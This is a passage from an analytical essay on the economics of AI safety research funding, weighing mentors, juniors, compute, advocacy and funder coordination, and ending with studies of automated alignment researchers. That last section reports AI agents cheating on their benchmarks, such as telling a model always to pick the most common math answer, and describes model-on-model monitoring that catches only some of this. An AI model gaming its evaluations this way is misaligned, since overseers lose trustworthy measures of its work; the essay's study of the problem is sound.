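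The framework works as long as every input goes into the same product. Suppose $1 million spent on mentors yields one theory project, and $1 million spent on compute yields three evaluations of new models. Whether mentors or compute is the binding constraint then depends on whether one theory project is worth more than three evaluations, which data on inputs can't settle.

Some safety work may also speed up the technology it guards against. The usual example is training language models on human ratings, which researchers developed partly for safety reasons and which later made chatbots useful enough to sell. If a researcher adds s units of safety and c units of speed, and each unit of speed does d units of harm, then

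marginal product = s − d·c

With s = 1 and c = 0.5, the researcher helps if d is below 2 and does harm if it is above 2. Karnofsky (2022), who was then helping to run what is now Coefficient Giving, treated even the sign of d as an open question in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*. If there were good arguments that AI is very hard to align, he wrote, funders could push for caution and coordination. If there were good arguments that it isn't, they could help the countries and companies most likely to use AI wisely move faster.

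The shadow prices in the earlier examples could not fall below zero, because a planner can always leave a harmful input idle. In a real field, an additional researcher can have negative value, because a funder cannot stop researchers whom somebody else pays.

A funder can avoid much of this problem by choosing among projects. She can prefer work with a small c without knowing d, and she can refuse projects she expects to do net harm, as the Long-Term Future Fund did. Safety researchers are few compared with the people who build AI, so c is probably small for most projects. But that is a guess, and researchers often learn what else their methods can be used for only after publishing them.

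### Juniors become mentors

In the static example another mentor adds 1.28 units a year and another junior adds 0.08. Suppose that after four years each junior has a 20 percent chance of becoming a mentor (an invented figure). From the fifth year on she adds, on average,

0.2 × 1.28 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.32 units a year

Over nine years, that comes to 4 × 0.08 + 5 × 0.32 = 1.92 units, compared with 9 × 1.28 = 11.52 units for someone who is a mentor from the start. Both totals assume that marginal products stay constant and that a unit in the ninth year is worth as much as a unit today.

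| Years left | Mentor's total | Junior's total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.12 | 0.32 | 16 |
| 6 | 7.68 | 0.96 | 8 |
| 9 | 11.52 | 1.92 | 6 |
| 15 | 19.20 | 3.84 | 5 |

The ratio keeps falling towards 4 but never reaches it. So a mentor still adds more than a junior over any period, and also adds more per dollar at the pay assumed earlier, $300,000 for a mentor and $100,000 for a junior. But a field that is short of mentors can't hire them at $300,000. With four years left, a donor does better to fund another mentor than juniors as long as the mentor costs less than $1.6 million a year, including the cost of finding her. With nine years left, that limit drops to about $730,000, even if juniors who become mentors earn a mentor's pay. So two donors who disagree only about how soon AI will transform the world may both be right to choose different inputs.

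A shortage of mentors can shrink as juniors become mentors themselves. If all 400 juniors in the example have the same odds of becoming mentors and nobody joins or leaves, the field has 180 mentors and 320 juniors after four years. Another mentor then adds only 0.82 units a year and another junior 0.26, so most of the shortage has disappeared without anybody hiring a mentor.

A junior's odds of promotion also depend on supervision. If an extra mentor raises the chance that each of four juniors becomes a mentor from 5 to 20 percent, she produces 0.6 of an additional mentor on average. Each promotion adds 1.2 units a year for five years, so her nine-year total rises by 3.6 units to 15.12, and the ratio rises from 6 back to about 8.

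Economists have long handled problems like this one by pricing an input at the value of everything it will produce, including other inputs. The method needs only a time horizon and a promotion rate. Training programmes could measure the rate by counting how many fellows from each cohort supervise others four years later, but evidence about the present doesn't include it. In the 2017 and 2018 surveys, leaders were asked what losing a hire for three years would cost, and three years is too short for a junior in this example to become a mentor.

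### Constraints missing from the list

In 2026, people who lobby governments about AI argued that safety research already produces more usable ideas than anyone applies. They said that no government requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, though experts have recommended it for years. They also quoted Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who thinks that about forty measures, none of them very hard, would remove much of the danger, but who has become much more pessimistic about how many of them AI companies have the time or desire to adopt.

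In its strongest form, the argument amounts to a Leontief function:

safety = min(R, W)

R is the number of usable results and W is the number that governments and companies are willing to apply. If R is larger than W, another result adds nothing, and neither does any input used to produce results. A mentor still produces 16 times as much research as a junior, but both have a shadow price of zero.

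If that is right, donors should fund advocates, of whom the field has few. In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Washington advocacy group Center for AI Policy, estimated that American AI governance employed about 203 full-time researchers and 56 advocates.

The fixed-proportions version is too strong, though. The lobbyists concede that nobody knows how to align a system far more capable than people, and some of them use research to build political will. They show officials experiments in which AI models behave dangerously, so R raises W. Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, tentatively puts the risk that AI systems take control at about 45 percent if the world tries roughly as hard as it does now, and about 19 percent under a strong international agreement. That suggests political will matters a great deal, but part of the reduction comes from the extra time for technical work, which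 helps only if useful research remains to be done.

Research results can also keep their value until they are needed. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* suggests accepting that political interest rises and falls and preparing for the next rise. If there is a one-in-four chance that governments will soon want more ideas than exist, a result prepared now is worth a quarter of what it would be worth at that moment, even while interest is low. To check how well results keep their value, an analyst could list the measures that were ready before an alarming incident and count how many became law within a year.

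An older worry is that good research problems are scarce. Karnofsky wrote in 2022 that very little alignment research was both relevant to the hardest parts of the problem and easy for a newcomer to start on. He thought that if somebody found such work, funders could put a lot of money and people into it, perhaps through a $1 billion prize. He estimated that fewer than 20 people across all organisations worked full-time on strategic questions of this kind.

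*How to turn money into AI safety?* argued that talented people were not the bottleneck, and that the field needed more training in the details of cutting-edge research, more research groups, and a way of vetting people that didn't distort the research. A commenter replied that the field couldn't provide these because researchers didn't yet understand the problem they were trying to solve. The commenter said that nobody could write the textbook, and that organisations couldn't take on many more people because they didn't know how to divide the work.

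They also disagreed about how money affects such a field. The commenter expected that large sums would lead applicants to learn to look good to funders, since nobody knew what else to select for. Another reader answered that applicants learn this from rejections, and that more money means fewer rejections. Both effects seem real, and which is larger probably depends on whether funders publish clear preferences.

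Problems that a newcomer can start on are easier to find than they were in 2022. The UK's Alignment Project, for instance, found dozens of proposals worth funding. It is less clear that they are the right problems. The essay *The Field of AI Alignment* argues that the field ends up working on easy problems, partly because it selects for researchers who do. Anthropic reports that it often meets researchers who want to reduce catastrophic risk but struggle to find work that they can do today and that developers will later find useful.

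If good problems are scarce, a field can look healthy by every measure in the earlier sections, with its posts filled and its budget spent, and still achieve little. Because mentors choose problems, this shortage is partly a shortage of mentors, provided that experienced researchers can tell which problems matter. The six researchers who valued the same 15 documents so differently are a reason to doubt that they can.

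### A field without a planner

The shadow prices in the earlier sections are calculated for one planner maximising one objective. AI safety has at least eleven sizeable funders, several governments and a handful of companies, and they want different things. Karnofsky noted that people who disagreed about how to value possible futures usually just concluded that they had different goals. He hoped somebody could work out a set of values that all of them would gain by acting on together.

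Economists have a standard way to describe such a compromise. Suppose one funder cares about preventing AI takeover and another about preventing engineered pandemics. Give the first funder's aims a weight of θ, between 0 and 1, and the second's a weight of 1 − θ. If another mentor is worth 3 units to the first funder and 1 to the second, and another grantmaker is worth 1 to the first and 2 to the second, then

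another mentor is worth 3θ + (1 − θ) = 1 + 2θ

another grantmaker is worth θ + 2(1 − θ) = 2 − θ

Mentors are the binding constraint for anyone who sets the weight θ above a third. If the same input were binding at every reasonable weight, it could be called the field's constraint. Otherwise, calling an input the field's constraint leaves unstated a choice about whose aims count.

A foundation with several causes can choose its funding bar. It decides what a dollar must achieve in any of them, then funds the projects in each field that meet that standard. In the earlier model, by contrast, the funder's budget is fixed and the bar follows from the projects it receives. Money left unspent under a chosen bar may mean only that the foundation thinks highly of its other options. If its trustees halve the bar, more projects qualify, though nothing about the research has changed.

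Without a planner, a field also keeps producing an input that has lost its value. A planner who saw fellows queuing for posts would train fewer of them and more supervisors. But each fellowship decides for itself how many fellows to train, and each can truthfully say that its graduates do well.

This difficulty is smaller for philanthropy than for the whole field, since most of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, which can plan its grants together. Other people can ask the narrower question of what their own money or working years would add, given what everybody else is likely to do. A donor who gives $1 million to a group that Coefficient Giving would otherwise have funded has in effect given it to Coefficient Giving's next-best project. She needs to predict how Coefficient Giving will react, which is hard, but she doesn't need to know what the field as a whole is maximising.

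### When software does part of the research

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that do a large part of a safety researcher's job. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did the work in a fellowship run by Anthropic, which sells the model behind the agents. For each of ten failures, such as deception or flattery, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model on one processor for about half an hour, saw the model's scores on several public benchmarks, and tried again.

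In all ten cases, the agents' leading method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents' methods with 30 proposals from 28 people who had at least a year's experience and a paper on one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures that people had worked on, but the people never saw a score, while the agents kept the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85 percent of the gap across several runs, compared with an average of 20 percent for six researchers. However, the agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

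Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and each researcher $150 an hour in pay. At those rates, five agents running for 48 hours cost $960, while one person working for eight hours cost $1,200. These totals exclude the cost of processors and of the time people spent building the test.

If the agents count as juniors, they would make mentors a much tighter constraint. In the earlier example of 100 mentors and 400 juniors, with σ still at 0.5, adding software equal to 4,000 juniors raises output from 160 to about 196, just under its ceiling of 200. Another mentor then adds 1.91 units a year instead of 1.28, and another human junior adds 0.001.

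But the study also tested part of what mentors do. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and 30 without one, and the two sets did about equally well, so the agents didn't need a person to set the direction for problems like these. People supplied the test. They chose the failures, picked benchmarks that covered each failure from several angles, and read samples of questions and answers to check that each benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

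Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which describes an earlier experiment from April, suggests that the main bottleneck in alignment research could become evaluating ideas instead of generating them. Two researchers had reached a score of 0.23 in a week, and nine agents raised it to 0.97 for about $18,000. The agents' best method brought no statistically significant improvement on a full-scale production model. Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right and told the model to pick it every time.

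Checking was hard in August too. Another copy of the same AI model monitored the agents, and Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. They rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their test could miss a drop of up to 11 to 13 points. The chosen methods made models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, though each drop was small enough to be due to chance. Spending half an hour reading about each of the 1,601 methods would take one person about 20 working weeks. People could instead read about only the leading methods, but they would then depend on the scores to identify them.

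"A researcher" is therefore no longer a clear unit. Leaving agents out of a head count understates the labour in the field, and including them requires deciding how many agents equal one person, which will differ by task. Compute and labour are also harder to separate, because a group can now buy processor time and get research work from it. Estimates of σ for compute and labour from years before 2025 describe a choice that companies no longer face in the same form.

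The framework can account for this if the analyst counts tasks instead of people, as Tadepalli does, and asks who or what can do each one. Anthropic similarly sees the benefit as giving researchers more time for vaguer and riskier problems once they hand over well-specified ones. Output is hardest to measure on the vaguer, riskier problems, so software would speed up the work an analyst can already value and leave people with work she can't. Evidence about juniors would also go out of date quickly. If a fellowship mainly trained people to run such experiments, its graduates' marginal product could collapse between one cohort and the next.

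The agents' success may also do harm, as an input with a negative marginal product does. In a further test, one Claude model worked for about 60 hours on an early version of a stronger one. It closed 65 percent of the safety gap with a small fraction of the training data, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. If the method holds up, companies could make new models acceptably safe with less work and release them sooner.
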